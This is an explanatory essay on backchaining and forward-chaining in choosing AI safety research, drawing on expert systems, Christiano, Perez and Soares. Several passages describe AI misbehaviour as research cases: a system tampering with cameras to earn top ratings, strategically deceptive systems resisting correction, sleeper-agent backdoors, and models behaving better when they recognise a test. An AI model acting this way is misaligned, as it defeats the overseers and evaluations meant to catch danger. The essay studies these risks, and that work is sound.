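# Backchaining and forward-chaining in choosing AI safety research and careers

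## What backchaining and forward-chaining mean

Backchaining and forward-chaining are two methods for deciding what to do next when the goal is a long way off. In backchaining, a person starts from the outcome they want and works out what it requires, then what that requires, until they reach something they can do now. In forward-chaining, a person starts from the skills, tools and promising results they already have, and extends whatever works. Both terms come from computer science, where they describe two ways a program can reason with rules. Researchers in AI safety (the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) use them to describe how people choose research projects and careers.

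The choice of method matters in AI safety because the daily work is so far from the outcome. A researcher may care about whether humanity survives the arrival of AI systems more capable than people, but what she can do today is something like train a small model, read a paper or run a test. Getting from that work to that outcome would take years and many steps by other people, from engineers to legislators. The programmer and activist Aaron Swartz described a similar gap in political campaigning in *A Theory of Change*. Most groups, he wrote, have a couple of steps at the beginning (write to a member of Congress, send a letter to the paper) and a couple at the end (switch to alternative energy, prevent global warming), and seem to expect a miracle in between. Backchaining fills in the missing steps by working backward from the outcome, and forward-chaining by working forward from what can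 be done now.

### Origin in expert systems and problem solving

An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice by applying a store of if–then rules. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began building in the early 1970s, advised physicians on the choice of drugs for patients with bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a 1984 book on the program, illustrates the two directions with a pair of rules:

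- If A, then B.
- If B, then C.

Suppose a system has the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C." In forward chaining, the system starts with a known fact, A, and uses the first rule to conclude B and the second to conclude C. In backward chaining, it starts by trying to determine whether C is true. It finds the rule that concludes C, which requires B, then the rule that concludes B, which requires A, and finally checks whether A is true.

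With only two rules, the directions look much alike, so suppose the set also contains "if A, then D" and "if E, then C". Starting from A, forward chaining now derives D as well. Backward chaining from C never reaches D, but it may check E, which turns out to be false. Forward chaining can therefore waste effort on true conclusions that are irrelevant to the goal, while backward chaining can waste it on conditions that would establish the goal but turn out to be false.

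*Rule-Based Expert Systems*, a page of University of Texas lecture notes, describes MYCIN's method under the name "backchaining". To establish a goal, the program first checks whether the goal is already among the known facts. If it is not, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to establish each of that rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule applies, the program asks the user. The process stops at a question that a physician can answer, whereas a person who backchains stops at a task they can begin.

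MYCIN's designers chose to work backward for practical reasons. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, a later chapter of the same book, contrasts the program with DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford system that worked out the structure of organic molecules. DENDRAL started from a mass spectrum (a record of the fragments into which a molecule breaks), which narrowed the possible structures so far that the program could generate candidates and run its rules forward to test them. MYCIN had no single piece of evidence that narrowed the possibilities this much. Its designers also thought it unreasonable to make a physician enter a selection of facts about the patient and then wait for the rules to fire. By working back from the diagnosis, the program could ask for the relevant facts, mostly as one-word answers. Even so, MYCIN, the best-known backward-chaining program, ran some rules forward where one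 answer immediately settled another. For example, an organism's identity determines how it reacts to a standard laboratory stain.

Means-ends analysis, a related idea from the theory of problem solving, compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them, and looks for an action that reduces differences of that kind. If the action is not yet possible, making it possible becomes the new goal. The method came to be closely associated with the program described in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958). For example, a traveller who needs to be in another city could cover the distance by train, but the train requires a ticket, so the next goal is to buy one. The move from train to ticket is backchaining. However, the choice of the train depends on where the traveller is, so means-ends analysis considers both the starting point and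 the goal from the outset.

### The arithmetic of search

Computer scientists treat problems of this kind as a search for a path through a branching network. If each step offers b options and the goal is d steps away, a search from one end that tries every option examines about b^d paths. Two searches that start from opposite ends and meet in the middle each cover half the distance, so together they examine about 2b^(d/2) paths. With b = 10 and d = 6, the search from one end examines about 1,000,000 paths, and the two searches together examine about 2,000.

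*Search Refinements*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), gives two conditions for this saving: checking whether the two searches have met must take very little computation, and the searches must meet. They will meet if both proceed breadth-first, which means trying every path of one step, then every path of two steps, and so on. If both proceed depth-first, following one path as far as it goes before trying another, they will probably miss each other. *Forward vs. Backward Search*, another page of Texas lecture notes, points out that breadth-first search may need a lot of storage. Similarly, a researcher with one plan worked back from the goal and one project worked forward from her current work is running two depth-first searches, and has no particular reason to expect them to meet.

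The number of options often differs between the two directions. If there are ten options at each step going forward but only three going backward, six steps produce 1,000,000 paths forward and 729 backward. The textbook's general principle is to search in the direction with fewer branches. In many AI problems that direction is backward, because a specific goal fixes many of the details in advance. But *Forward, Backward and Interleaved Chaining*, a set of notes from Middlesex University, explains that chaining forward is better when there are few ways to proceed from the present state and many ways of fulfilling the goal. In chess, for example, White has twenty legal first moves, but there are far too many possible checkmates to list.

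Waypoints reduce the work further. A route between two rooms on different floors has to pass through the elevator, so *Search Refinements* suggests splitting the search into three parts, from room to elevator, from floor to floor, and from elevator to room. If the route has six steps with ten options each, splitting it into three two-step searches leaves about 300 paths to check. This helps only if the waypoints lie on a path to the goal, and a badly chosen one can make the problem harder or even impossible to solve. The same applies to intermediate milestones that a research field agrees on.

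A complete backward search, known as dynamic programming, can also work out how far every position is from the goal, so that anyone can look up their best next step wherever they start. This would be very useful in AI safety, because people enter the field with very different skills. The technique needs a finite map and is most useful when the goal seldom changes.

### Where the analogy fails

A backward search needs a goal it can start from. *Direction of Search*, from an older edition of the same textbook, notes that many problems provide only a test for recognising a goal once the search reaches it. "AI goes well" is vaguer still, since reasonable people could look at the same future and disagree about whether AI had gone well. Researchers who backchain therefore substitute a narrower target. For example, *Have an unreasonably specific story about the future*, a post on the web forum LessWrong,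 starts from lowering the odds that humanity destroys itself with superintelligent AI. A narrower target makes the search possible but may leave out something that mattered.

A researcher also has no full list of the available moves. A chess player knows every legal move, but a researcher does not know which techniques will exist next year. She may abandon a route back from the goal because she lacks a tool that somebody is about to invent. The values of b and d are also unknown in research, so she cannot use the formulas above to calculate how much effort planning from both ends would save. The formulas support only the qualitative point that long chains with many options at each step quickly become unmanageable from one end. And while a computer can examine a path very quickly, a researcher may have to spend months on a step to learn whether it is possible at all.

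Steps in the real world also succeed only with some probability. If a plan has six steps, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 26 per cent of the time. MYCIN's designers faced a similar difficulty, because most medical rules support a conclusion without proving it. They made the program consider every rule that bore on a hypothesis instead of stopping at the first that succeeded. Similarly, a planner should look for more than one route. With two independent plans like the one above, the chance that at least one works is about 46 per cent.

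MYCIN's rules also differ logically from a chain of requirements. The rule "if B, then C" means that B is enough for C, whereas a person who asks what an outcome *requires* is looking for a condition without which the outcome cannot happen. Preventing the release of a deceptive AI model may require a way to detect deception, but a company could detect deception and release the model anyway. A chain of requirements identifies necessary work, but it can look complete even if all that work together would not be enough.

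### Terms that resemble the pair

Some researchers, including Perez in *How I select alignment research projects*, use "top-down" and "bottom-up" for nearly the same distinction. In general usage, though, those words refer to the level of detail. A top-down planner settles the broad outline before the details, and can work through that outline either backward from the goal or forward from the starting point.

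Forecasting estimates what will happen, whereas backchaining and forward-chaining are ways of choosing what to do. A backchainer still needs forecasts, such as an estimate of how many years remain before a given type of AI system exists. Backchaining is more similar to backcasting, which planners in energy and environmental policy use to describe a desirable future for a whole society and work back to the policies that could lead there. Backcasting produces plans for governments and industries, while a backchainer is usually looking for a task that one person or team can start.

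The trade-off between exploring and exploiting is separate from the choice between backchaining and forward-chaining. Exploring means trying options of unknown value, and exploiting means continuing with the best option found so far. Both forward-chainers and backchainers can do either. A forward-chainer explores when she runs ten quick experiments and exploits when she spends a year on the most promising one. A backchainer explores by sketching several routes to the goal and exploits by committing to one.

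"Backchaining" also has a narrower technical meaning, unrelated to choosing projects. In *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, adamShimi (2020) used it to mean taking a suspected problem with AI systems and working out how training could produce it.

### Finding a project and justifying it

Whether someone finds a project by backchaining or forward-chaining does not determine how they may defend it. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* notes that the validity of an argument is established in the same way whether the system ran forward or backward. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish the context of discovery from the context of justification.

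A researcher might notice an odd result while playing with a model, pursue it because it is interesting, and only later ask what good it could do. If she can then work back from a worthwhile outcome to her result and defend each step, the project is as well supported as if she had planned it that way. An objection to forward-chaining as a way of *finding* work therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the work itself.

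This defence has limits. A sound chain shows that the project could help, but not that it is better than the alternatives, which a forward-chainer may never have considered. Unlike the rules in an expert system, the links in a research plan are matters of judgement, and the person judging them here already wants the chain to hold. Presenting the project as the result of a search back from the goal makes things worse, because it implies a comparison that never took place.

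People trying to give such a justification often use three terms. A *theory of change* is a stated chain of causes leading from a piece of work to its intended outcome. Swartz used the phrase more narrowly, for the method of reasoning backward from a goal, and called the opposite method a "theory of action". In his example, the goal is to cut the US defence budget. Working from a theory of action, a blogger writes a blog post about the budget and an academic publishes papers. Someone working from a theory of change asks how the budget would actually fall. Congress would have to pass a smaller one, which would take a majority vote, so somebody would have to persuade those politicians and would therefore need to find out whom they trust. The broader sense, in which a theory of change can be built backward from the outcome or forward from the work, is now more useful. A commenter on *Why a theory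 of change is better than a theory of action*, a forum post that applies Swartz's distinction to life choices, made the related point that WikiLeaks had a theory of how one mechanism could bring about change but no specific plan with multiple steps.

*Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of effort is likely to produce. A problem can be very important and still intractable, if another year of work would make little progress on it. Forward-chaining produces evidence about tractability with little extra effort, because a method that already works on a small case gives some reason to expect more progress. Backchaining can lead to an important problem that nobody knows how to start solving.

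*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. If a team publishes a useful safety technique that another group would have published three months later, the team's counterfactual impact is roughly the value of having the technique three months sooner. That value depends on what happens in those months. Neither backchaining nor forward-chaining is enough by itself to estimate counterfactual impact. For example, a researcher may backchain correctly from a goal to a task and then find that five other groups are already doing it.

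## How a research project is chosen in each direction

A researcher who backchains begins by writing down the outcome she wants and finishes with a task for the week. *Theory of change*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, also calls this method "backward induction" or "backwards mapping". In AI safety it helps to add a way of discarding poor plans early and a check at the end, which makes five steps:

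1. State the outcome.
2. Name the critical paths, meaning the few broad routes by which the outcome could come about.
3. Ask what each path requires.
4. Ask the same about each answer, until one of the answers is something she can do.
5. Go back over the chain and ask whether each link is realistic.

### From a distant outcome to a job

A writer on LessWrong starts from the goal of lowering the odds that humanity destroys itself with superintelligent AI. He sees two critical paths: making people more likely to build such a system safely, or making them less likely to build an unsafe one. Some technical research serves the first path, and most governance work serves the second. If a plan is unlikely to help with either, he rejects it before spending time on its details.

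He then asks why somebody might take a job on the team that tests a leading AI company's models for biological risk. His chain runs roughly as follows:

- Evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do) provide information about danger. They do not make a model safer, so they can help only by stopping people from building or releasing an unsafe one.
- To do that, the information has to affect a decision, either about regulation or about training or releasing a model that the tests have flagged.
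- A company is more likely to listen to its own evaluation team than to outsiders, so the job should be inside the company.
- Biological risk is serious enough that bad results might lead the company to hold back a model or slow down.
- The particular evaluation tells the company something meaningful about that risk.
- The action is therefore to join the team and work on that evaluation.

He thinks the weakest assumption is that the company has a reasonable chance of slowing down or adding protections because of what its evaluators find. Someone who doubts this has much less reason to take the job, however good the tests are.

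The weakest link deserves the most attention, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous in this way, a 50 per cent chance that the evaluation would reveal the danger, and a 10 per cent chance that the company would act on the finding. The chance that the evaluation prevents a dangerous release is then 0.5 per cent. Improving the evaluation so that it has a 60 per cent chance of revealing the danger raises this to 0.6 per cent. Raising the chance that the company acts from 10 to 20 per cent instead doubles it to 1 per cent. A candidate for the job might therefore learn more from asking how the company responded to earlier warnings than from studying the evaluation's design. She might also look for a way around the weak link, such as giving the results to a regulator that can block a release.

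A chain this detailed gives other people something definite to criticise, even though the writer does not intend it as a forecast or expect it to come true exactly. If a person cannot imagine even one such story, that is a worrying sign about her plan. The detail also saves work later. An evaluator who has accepted the early links can ask only the last two questions about each new test (does it bear on the risk, and is it worth building?) and reconsider every few months whether the company will listen.

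The check at the end only works if finding a broken link can change the plan. If a colleague convinces the evaluator that her employer ignores its evaluation team, and she carries on as before, the chain was probably not her reason for taking the job.

A sound chain may not lead to the best action, because the chain alone doesn't compare that action with others. The same writer gives the example of talking to friends and family about the risk of extinction. International coordination needs politicians, politicians respond to the public, and friends are members of the public, so each step is sound. But writing to a legislator might do much more. He compares such options by imagining an archery target. For a treaty between the United States and China, the two presidents are at the centre, their closest advisers are in the next ring, and the policy writers those advisers read are in the ring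 outside that. He guesses that each ring has a fifth to a tenth of the influence of the one inside it, which would give the policy writers 1/25 to 1/100 of the presidents' influence. A person can gain influence by moving inward or by reaching very many people further out, as an organisation does when it teaches thousands of students a year.

### Starting from a disaster and breaking a link

Good outcomes are hard to describe in detail, and some researchers find it easier to describe how things would go wrong. They write out a story that ends in disaster and look for a step they can prevent.

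An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum explains the idea with a bomb that is about to explode near some people. Ordinary backchaining might go badly here, because it could lead from keeping people safe to defusing the bomb, then to learning about bombs, and then to taking a class that there is no time to take. Another approach is to trace how the bomb would hurt people. A timer reaches zero, current flows to the explosive, and metal fragments fly outward and hit people who are standing close by with nothing in the way. Each part of this sequence suggests a solution. Someone could stop the timer, cut the circuit, move the people or put a wall in front of them.

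A plan for a good outcome fails if any necessary step fails, but preventing a disaster requires blocking only one of the steps it depends on. Starting from a possible disaster is therefore attractive to a researcher who can work on only a small part of the problem.

The essay's author applies the method to an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which has four parts:

- People will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves.
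- Those systems will pursue large-scale, long-term goals of their own.
- By default, those goals will conflict with what people want.
- The systems will use their abilities to gain control of humanity's future.

He spends little time on the first and last claims, because strong economic incentives push companies to build capable systems and deploy them widely. The claims about goals look less certain, so he breaks those down further. Training could produce a system that pursues goals because it rewards good performance on a task, and pursuing a goal helps with many tasks. This leads him to ask whether some kinds of training avoid this result, and which useful tasks do not need a goal-seeking system. Predicting data may be one such task. He also breaks down the claim that the goals will conflict with human wishes, which raises further questions, such as how to make an AI system tolerate mistakes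 in how its designers specified its goals. Research on corrigibility, which aims at systems that accept correction from people, addresses that question. He ends up with six questions and can match each to existing research.

Breaking a link protects people only from the disaster in the story. The author compares this to checking a thousand-line computer program, where finding no bug in the first ten lines gives a programmer only slightly more reason to trust the program. The method's value therefore depends on how many ways things can go wrong. Removing a few identifiable dangers achieves a lot if AI would probably turn out well otherwise, but if almost every way of building it ends badly, a researcher can prevent one disaster after another and barely reduce the overall risk. The story may also get the cause of the danger wrong. Someone who fears that an AI system will rewrite its own code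 to escape its constraints might spend years preventing that, while the real danger comes from the goals the system learned in training.

### Proposing a method and looking for a way it fails

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano combines the two approaches in his 2021 essay *My research methodology*. He wants to avoid AI systems that strategically deceive people and resist correction, which he calls "egregiously misaligned". He proposes a training method that might avoid this, then tries to think of a plausible story in which the trained system is egregiously misaligned anyway. If he finds one, he rejects or repairs the proposal. The story can be unlikely as long as it is consistent with what he knows about the world, because he wants a method that would work in the worst case.

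Christiano's first example is a system that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show if it takes a given series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system then searches for plans whose videos would earn high ratings. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the people rating it. It finds a plan that gains influence in ways they cannot recognise and uses that influence to tamper with the cameras. The resulting videos look better than would be possible without tampering, so the plan receives the highest rating. Christiano thinks this kind of failure is fairly likely eventually, but the story only has to be plausible for him to reject the proposal.

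Because the raters missed something, he next considers giving them AI assistants to point out consequences they had not noticed. This proposal fails in a different story. The main system has built a picture of the world that includes events no camera records, such as what code is running on a particular computer, and that picture is too complex to divide into pieces the assistants could check. People could refuse to use the system, but they would then fall behind competitors who use it. He therefore proposes searching only for pictures of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help.

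He tests the stories themselves. In the one he tells against that third proposal, an AI system simulates the world atom by atom. This is impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He then asks whether the proposal would also fail in a more realistic story, and concludes that it would. A system could use concepts that are simpler than human ones, or merely alien, without simulating every atom. So he goes back to improving the proposal.

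This is still backchaining, because every task follows from the requirement that no plausible failure story exists. It also avoids a difficulty with long chains, since inventing a story usually takes much less time than finding out how a real system behaves. But the only test is whether thoughtful people find the story plausible, and they may overlook a failure that an experiment would reveal.

Christiano wants theory and experiments to proceed at the same time because he does not expect theory alone to be enough. He puts the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, and the chance that no major theoretical insight is coming, so that only experimental work matters, at perhaps 50 per cent. Even if he finds a very good method, he expects making it work in practice to take orders of magnitude more work than the theory. If every proposal fails, he hopes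 to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why the problem may be impossible to solve in the worst case, which would at least identify the assumptions that a workable method needs.

### From a quick experiment to a project

Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described a very different routine in a 2024 interview with Henry Sleight and Mikita Balesni. Perez works in both directions, but his routine for forward-chaining has four stages:

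1. Try something small in an area that other researchers already consider important. The experiment may take a day, a couple of hours or a few messages to a model.
2. Write up the results and the reasons they might matter. He often does this in a document of about two pages that sets out the problem, a possible solution and the experiments he would run.
3. Send it to people whose judgement he respects, both on AI safety and on the practical details.
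4. Use their comments and general reaction to decide whether to continue.

Much of the thinking about a project's importance happens when reviewers send their comments. Perez says that the most useful comment at this stage is often that the project would not matter much even if it succeeded completely. To judge this, reviewers have to check the links between the project's success and a good outcome. Unlike in backchaining, they do this after a day or two of experiments, when they have results to discuss and the researcher has little to lose by stopping.

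For example, around the time of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, Perez wanted to know whether models could learn from written comments as well as from ratings. He spent a day or two on initial experiments, which suggested that a model could use such comments when they appeared in its prompt. That gave him a reason to develop a training method around them. Few alignment researchers worked with language models at the time, so quick experiments often produced new findings.

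He also has warning signs that a researcher will learn too slowly from a project. He becomes wary when one round of experiments takes longer than a day, because he can no longer start a run in the evening and read the results in the morning. A round of more than a week is worse. Another bad sign is a month of setup before the first experiment can run. In a month of twenty working days, a researcher can adjust her approach about twenty times if each round takes a day, and about four times if each takes a week. If setup takes the whole month, she has learned nothing from experiments by the end of it.

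A warning sign is a reason to look for a simpler experiment that would give similar information, but Perez allows exceptions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, may have needed many months of full-time work by skilled people before it gave results. He thinks some ideas are good enough to justify that much work. A quick experiment can't identify those ideas in advance, so a researcher has to argue for them from what they could achieve, much as a backchainer would.

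Deciding when to stop a project can be difficult too. Perez describes a common trap in which a project makes some progress but never produces a clear result. If the researcher asks whether continuing would be useful, the answer is nearly always yes. Perez finds it more helpful to keep other promising projects in mind and ask whether one of them would be better. This takes opportunity cost into account and makes switching easier emotionally, because the researcher is moving towards something she finds more exciting.

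### How models came to write their own tests

Perez's work on model-written evaluations is an example of this routine. He wanted to know whether language models would say they sought power or express other undesirable tendencies. He wrote some test questions and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers then wrote many more examples. Each round took about a week, and the task was harder to explain to the workers than he had expected. At this point the evaluations took up about a fifth of his time, and another project took most of the rest.

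One Friday he told his collaborators that he would spend the weekend getting language models to write the evaluations instead. He started sampling from models the next day, and by the end of the weekend he had a set of evaluations that worked. The method later produced hundreds. The results looked so much more promising than his main project that he dropped it and continued with the evaluations.

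He wanted to test models for undesirable tendencies both before and after the weekend, and only his way of producing the tests changed. The slow work beforehand also mattered, because it had shown him exactly which part of the process was causing the delay. This is one researcher's recollection of a success, and it doesn't show how many other weekends of this kind produced nothing useful, though a failed attempt would have taken him only two days.

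In another of Perez's projects, the purpose changed along with the method. As an intern at the AI company DeepMind, he was looking for difficult questions on which to test ways of supervising AI systems when people do not know the answers. He searched large collections of questions that people had typed into Google, but found most of them too factual. A colleague suggested having a language model write the questions and sent him some impressive examples right after their meeting. The team changed direction that week and eventually produced a paper on using language models to find inputs that make other language models misbehave. The result was useful, but it answered a different question from the one that started the project, so the original reason for the work could no longer justify it.

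### What the method needs from other people

Perez says that pure forward-chaining will probably work less well for junior researchers unless a mentor gives them a good direction or tells them whether theirs makes sense. His own account suggests that the method depends partly on other people's judgment. He does not claim especially strong intuitions about alignment, and he relies partly on knowing which problems other researchers take seriously. His colleagues at Anthropic also tend to be drawn to certain problems, which helps him find good ones. A beginner working alone can copy the quick experiments but has no one to tell her that a result is unimportant. Critics see relying on other people's interests as a weakness even in experienced researchers. Perez recommends the method partly because he has seen beginners lose months to reading.

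Beginners also have trouble keeping alternatives open. Perez could compare his evaluations with his main project because he was working on both, but he advises most junior researchers against splitting their time. Every project takes a fixed number of hours each week for meetings, reading and remembering the code, and it takes more for someone new to the field. He estimates that a beginner who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves close to nothing, while 30 hours leaves about 10 productive ones. On that estimate, a beginner who splits 40 hours evenly between two projects gets almost nothing done, while spending all 40 on one project leaves at least 20 productive hours. He therefore suggests that beginners explore alternatives through conversations and two-page proposals, and pause their main project for a week if an alternative looks much better.

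Quick experiments cannot settle every choice. One of Perez's examples is research on model organisms, AI models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. An experiment can show whether the training worked, but researchers first have to decide which flaw would be worth demonstrating. Evan Hubinger, one of Perez's collaborators, spent a week thinking about this. His thinking partly led to their work on sleeper agents, models with hidden bad behaviour that standard safety training sometimes fails to remove. Perez later gave this work as an example of backchaining.

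Many projects mix the two directions. Perez's team decided to work on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave, because it expected failures there to cause serious harm soon. But the team had no firm view about the best approach. It could train the model to resist such inputs, add a monitor that checks the model while it is in use, or examine the model's internal workings, and it planned to choose among these based on early results. Balesni, who tests models for deceptive planning at Apollo, said that in such cases the topic is chosen from the top down and the method from the bottom up. He asked whether Perez's projects were always chosen this way. Perez gave a counterexample, a small project on whether models know they are being tested. He knew that other people cared about the topic but had never ranked it against other topics, and he pursued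 it because he thought he could get interesting evidence quickly.

### One question approached from both ends

That small project raises the question of whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. A researcher could reach this question by either method. The routes below are hypothetical examples, except for Perez's first steps.

A backchainer could arrive at it from the job on the biological-risk team. An evaluation helps only if the company acts on the results and the results reflect how the model will behave once the public can use it. If the model recognises the test and behaves more cautiously than usual, the company may release a dangerous model with good scores. So she needs to compare the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use. She could write 100 harmful requests, each in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like a message from a customer.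 Suppose the model helps with 2 of the test versions and 10 of the customer versions. A company that saw only the test results would underestimate the problem by a factor of five.

If she started from a disaster, she would reach the same link but find more ways to break it. She could make tests harder to distinguish from real use, look for signs that a model has recognised a test, or limit what the model can do after release so that less depends on the test results.

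Perez came to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, by forward-chaining. He woke up with an idea for a question to put to a model, tried it and saw something interesting. He knew that researchers cared about the topic but had not spent half a day reading about it first. A forward-chainer who began this way might next show the model 200 passages, half from tests and half from ordinary conversations, and ask which came from tests. If the model did well, she would write up the result and send it to colleagues. One of them would probably ask whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and she would need the paired requests to find out.

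At this point both researchers need the same experiment. The backchainer's gap between 2 and 10 might have nothing to do with recognition, because the customer versions could be longer or more persuasive. She has to find out whether the gap is larger for the pairs in which the model can identify the test. The forward-chainer already has a way to measure whether the model can identify it, but she needs the behavioural comparison to show that her result matters.

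A researcher who worked like Christiano would then look for a story in which the experiment misleads them both. In one story, the model recognises both versions as tests because real customers rarely write such tidy messages. It behaves well in both, so the gap disappears and the researchers wrongly conclude that the company can trust its test results. They could guard against this by including real messages that customers have agreed to share.

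The two researchers are most likely to choose different next projects when a result is disappointing. Suppose the model identifies 95 per cent of the tests but behaves the same way in both versions. The backchainer should move on, because that link in her chain looks sound for now and others are weaker, such as whether the company acts on bad results at all. The forward-chainer has a striking finding about recognition and many easy ways to extend it, such as testing other models or finding out which words let the model recognise a test. She may spend a year on these extensions unless somebody asks what the extra detail is for.

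Suppose the model cannot identify which passages are tests, but still behaves more cautiously in the test versions. A forward-chainer who started by asking it to identify tests would have seen a weak result on the first day and probably tried something else. The backchainer would have found the problem because her chain included measuring behaviour.

The forward-chainer is more likely to find problems that no backchainer has thought of. While trying out questions, she might notice the model answering a real customer's request carelessly because it mistakes the request for a test with nothing at stake. The backchainer had no reason to look for this, because she was worried that models would behave better in tests than in real use.

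## The charge against forward-chaining: drift into work that does not matter

A forward-chainer can do careful work for years, publish regularly and still have no effect on whether advanced AI turns out well. Each project follows sensibly from the last, but nobody has checked where the series is heading. Critics think this kind of drift is the usual result of choosing work by what looks doable. Their case has four parts:

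1. Most possible research projects do almost nothing for the outcome.
2. The ease of a project, or of publishing its results, is a poor guide to how much it matters.
3. If a project is easy, somebody else will probably do it soon.
4. A researcher should therefore start from the bottleneck, the part of the problem that limits overall progress.

If most projects achieve little, and easy ones are no more likely to matter than hard ones, a researcher who looks for easy projects will usually pick one that achieves little. Even if she picks an important one, her contribution may be small if someone else was about to do the same work.

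### Most projects achieve very little

Nobody can yet tell which of today's projects will affect the outcome, so people who make this charge tend to argue from other fields. One writer on LessWrong uses cancer research. He argues that if most of the work in a field is predictably useless, its researchers will come to judge success by standards unrelated to usefulness, partly to defend their own work. He predicts the same would happen in AI alignment if a government suddenly spent $100 billion on it, because people would relabel their existing projects to get the money. He admits that his figures on cancer trials do not show that most cancer research is useless.

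Even if the claim is true, it applies to planned projects as well as opportunistic ones. The result depends on how well a researcher filters her ideas. Suppose that 5 of every 100 ideas matter, and that her colleagues approve 80 per cent of the ideas that matter and 20 per cent of those that don't. They will approve 4 ideas that matter and 19 that don't, so about 17 per cent of her approved projects matter. Having a second, equally accurate group independently review the approved projects would raise that share to about 46 per cent.

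Forward-chaining can therefore work even when good projects are rare, as long as the reviewers are independent. If the second group has the same interests and blind spots as the first, it will approve the same 23 ideas and the figure will stay at 17 per cent. This is a concern about Perez's routine, which relies on colleagues to judge whether a quick result matters. Their shared taste helps him if it is good, but they are unlikely to notice if it is bad.

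### Ease as a guide to importance

The streetlight effect takes its name from a joke about a man who loses his keys in the dark and looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there. A researcher makes the same mistake if she studies whatever her tools can measure and assumes the danger lies there.

Researchers quickly take on projects that are both easy and important, so we should expect the easy projects left over to be mostly unimportant and the important ones to be mostly hard. In a well-explored area, the fact that nobody has done an easy project is slight evidence that it doesn't matter.

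But new tools can suddenly make important work easy. Perez tells his collaborators to play with each new generation of models, because a new ability such as handling images raises many questions that nobody has had time to study. He is more cautious about older areas, such as how image-recognition systems resist deceptive inputs, where he would tell a newcomer to spend longer on the existing research first. The argument from leftover projects is much weaker in the months after a new kind of model appears.

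A deeper version of the charge is that experiments on today's models cannot reach the hard part of the problem at all. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, made this case in 2022 in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He went through a variety of research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting one problem in particular, which he calls the "sharp left turn". His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

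- Training makes a system more capable and can also make it better behaved, a little at a time.
- At some point the system starts to gain abilities in other ways. Humans offer a precedent, since much of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks, not from their genes.
- The new abilities work across many kinds of task, but the good behaviour does not spread in the same way. Evolution shaped humans to have children, and humans invented birth control.
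- Methods that kept the system safe until then are therefore likely to fail when it becomes most dangerous.

If Soares is right, quick experiments, a forward-chainer's greatest advantage, are worth much less than they seem. Her method may succeed in a hundred of them, but they all take place before the turn. To show how little anyone knows about the problem, Soares asks how to build an AI system that reliably converts as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is far simpler to define than human welfare, yet he thinks researchers have basically no idea how to give a system even that goal in a way that survives the turn.

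Several of the researchers Soares criticised replied. Rohin Shah agreed that the plans he considers do not engage much with a sharp left turn, but said this was mostly because he thinks one is unlikely. He was trying to solve the problem in the situations he does expect. Richard Ngo gave Soares's view about a 20 per cent chance of being right and asked why Soares was so confident. Soares had looked at many clever ideas and expected them all to fail, but Ngo replied that the ideas that rescue a field are often ones nobody has considered yet.

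Paul Christiano disagreed about method because he thinks researchers should find the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely and work on those, even if they suspect others will appear later. The alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that describing the problem properly might itself be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already describe will fail automatically. Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant being able to give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, and revise the picture if it turns out to be wrong, which doesn't require a formal description. He did not yet understand the sharp left turn in that way. Wentworth said he basically accepted this answer.

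Other readers complained that Soares had argued against imaginary versions of researchers instead of quoting their work, a flaw he acknowledged in the essay. One person working on Christiano's programme said Soares had got its purpose wrong. The programme aims to get an AI system to report what it knows. Its researchers do not assume that a system could report its own deception, because it might not know it was being deceptive.

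The exchange weakens the link between the streetlight effect and forward-chaining. Christiano works backward from a requirement that no plausible story should end in disaster, yet Soares still thinks he is looking in the wrong place. A researcher who plans backward from a mistaken picture of the danger can also end up working on what is easy to study instead of what matters. Pessimism about current work does not settle the matter either. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* agrees that the field is off track, because current methods depend on human supervision and people will not be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves. But it treats this as a solvable machine-learning problem that researchers can study experimentally as models improve, so on its view the work that is feasible is getting closer to the work that matters.

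### Work that somebody else would have done

A critic commenting on Perez's interview said he would not hold Perez up as an example of choosing good projects. He summarised Perez's method as working forward from what seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. He expected this to produce publications and discussion but "basically-zero counterfactual impact", because somebody else would probably have done something similar and the work would not change how people think about AI or build it. He said he did not mean that Perez was a bad researcher in general.

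Wentworth calls this kind of success "leading the parade". The person at the front of a marching band seems to decide where it goes, but if she turned down a side street, the band would carry on along the planned route. Similarly, a scientist may become famous for a discovery that others were about to make. Wentworth's main example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently around the same time. His counterexample is Claude Shannon's information theory. The main earlier work was about twenty years old, nobody had made much progress since, and no new tool or data explained the timing. Shannon may therefore have developed the theory decades before anyone else would have.

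So it helps to ask how long the discovery would otherwise have taken. Suppose a team publishes a method for monitoring AI systems, and companies use it to stop four serious failures a month, or 240 over five years. If another group would have published the same method six months later, the first team deserves credit for stopping only the 24 failures in those six months. Suppose the team could instead have developed a method that stops only one failure a month, but that nobody else would have found for five years. That work would have stopped 60 failures, so it would have been the better choice even though the method is less useful.

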